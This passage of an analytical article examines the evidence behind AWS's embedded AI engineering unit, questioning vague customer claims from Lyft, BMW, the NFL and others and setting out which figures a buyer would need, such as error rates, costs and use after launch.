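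The Allen Institute, a biology research nonprofit, has several technology suppliers. According to Columbia University's *Funding Forward* (2026), AWS supplied computing and AI infrastructure for the institute's Brain Knowledge Platform, a public database covering more than 34 million brain cells. Google was also involved, according to the headline of GeekWire's *Allen Institute taps AWS, Google to spur ‘aha moments’ in neuroscience* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that in February the institute announced work with Anthropic on agents for jobs that can take months, such as data analysis. Mitchell has said that AWS's embedded engineers worked at the institute, but it is unclear what they built. If the institute's research speeds up, it will be hard to tell which supplier was responsible.

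AWS has described a Draft Combine Hub for the NBA that gives fans decades of data on young players. It resembles the NFL's draft products, and its connection with AWS FDE is also unclear.

### Results from BMW, Jabil and Lyft

Amazon cited three older projects to support the launch and correctly attributed them to the Innovation Center. The center worked with BMW "to reduce service disruptions across 23 million connected vehicles". The 23 million figure is the size of BMW's fleet, and Amazon didn't say how much disruptions fell. The center also helped Jabil build an assistant for the factory floor, which was in use within three weeks. That was fast, but a buyer would also want to know whether Jabil's factories now have fewer faults or shorter stoppages.

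Lyft resolves drivers' support issues "87% faster", but Amazon didn't say in its announcement how long they took before. Companies usually use this phrase to mean that the time fell by 87 percent, which would cut an hour to about eight minutes. It could also mean that Lyft works at 1.87 times the old speed, which would cut an hour to 32 minutes.

Even then, the average can fall sharply without helping the drivers who most need it. Suppose 90 of every 100 drivers have a simple question, which used to take an hour to resolve and now takes an agent one minute. The other ten have a serious problem, such as missing pay, that still takes an hour. The average would fall by 88 percent. Lyft could show whether this is happening by publishing separate times for simple and serious issues, along with the share of drivers who had to ask again.

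### What AWS has reported since the launch

AWS's managers have often discussed the unit since June, but they have mostly described plans. In the summer Taimur Rashid pointed CRN to the center's earlier work, and in November Julia Chen gave Haranas an expected rather than actual time to production. In December Alla Simoneau said that companies short of workers were redesigning their operations for the smaller staff they expect to have, but Stevens's article names no customer that her physical AI team has helped.

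The most specific result from embedded engineers this autumn came from Caylent, an AWS partner. Besides the savings already described, Caylent's client Smarsh increased the share of its code covered by tests by about 30 percent, Haranas reported. BBVA and 3M reported better accuracy with AWS Context, but they were testing that product rather than working with a pod.

AWS's silence about newer projects isn't strong evidence against the unit. A 45-day project that began on 1 July ended in mid-August, so the customer won't have six months of results until February 2027. Large companies may also need their lawyers' permission to publish results. The NFL's assistant is already in its second season, though, so the league could report how many subscribers returned to it.

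AWS or another supplier published or helped to produce nearly all of these accounts. AWS also chose the six customers from more than 1,000 past clients, so their results may not be typical. By the count AWS gave Kell, up to 35 percent of the center's 2025 projects had not gone into production. An honest account of a stalled project would probably help a buyer more than another success story.

### Speed and what a buyer should measure

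Francessca Vasquez defended speed as the measure of the unit's success, calling it the "currency that the customers are always talking about", Quartz reported. She told Bensinger that customers should get value sooner than they had from traditional projects.

Speed was a good measure for the NFL because a fantasy football assistant delivered in January is useless until the next season. Most companies have no such deadline and need to know whether the system is accurate, what it costs, and whether people still use it after the engineers leave. The table lists the most useful figures from the customers AWS named.

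| Measure | Best figure available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time to launch | Eight weeks for the NFL's Fantasy AI | How long a similar project would take without AWS |
| Time per task | 30 minutes for a repair estimate at Cox, down from 8–48 hours | Staff time, as distinct from waiting |
| Error rate | 10 percent of Fantasy AI's answers not approved in tests | Errors in real use |
| Cost per task | Fantasy AI's cost cut by 45 percent | The cost in dollars |
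| Use after six months | Over two million interactions at Southwest, with Salesforce's product | A similar figure for a project by AWS's engineers |
| Independence | Over 90 percent fewer engineering hours per new client at Ricoh | Who repairs and extends the system |

Vasquez's other measure, how quickly customers learn new skills, is closer to what a buyer needs, but only if AWS tests those skills. AWS could have the customer's engineers repair a broken copy of the system, ideally timing them and repeating the test six months later.

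Judging a pod by its speed could also encourage it to launch too early. Suppose the insurer could have its burst-pipe agent in 45 days with 10 percent of decisions wrong, or in 75 days with 3 percent wrong. The insurer handles 30,000 claims a year, each mistake costs $100 to fix, and the agent saves $1.2 million a year before mistakes. Launching 30 days earlier is worth about $100,000. But the faster version makes 2,100 more mistakes a year, which cost $210,000, so the insurer loses the benefit of the early launch within six months unless somebody improves the agent.
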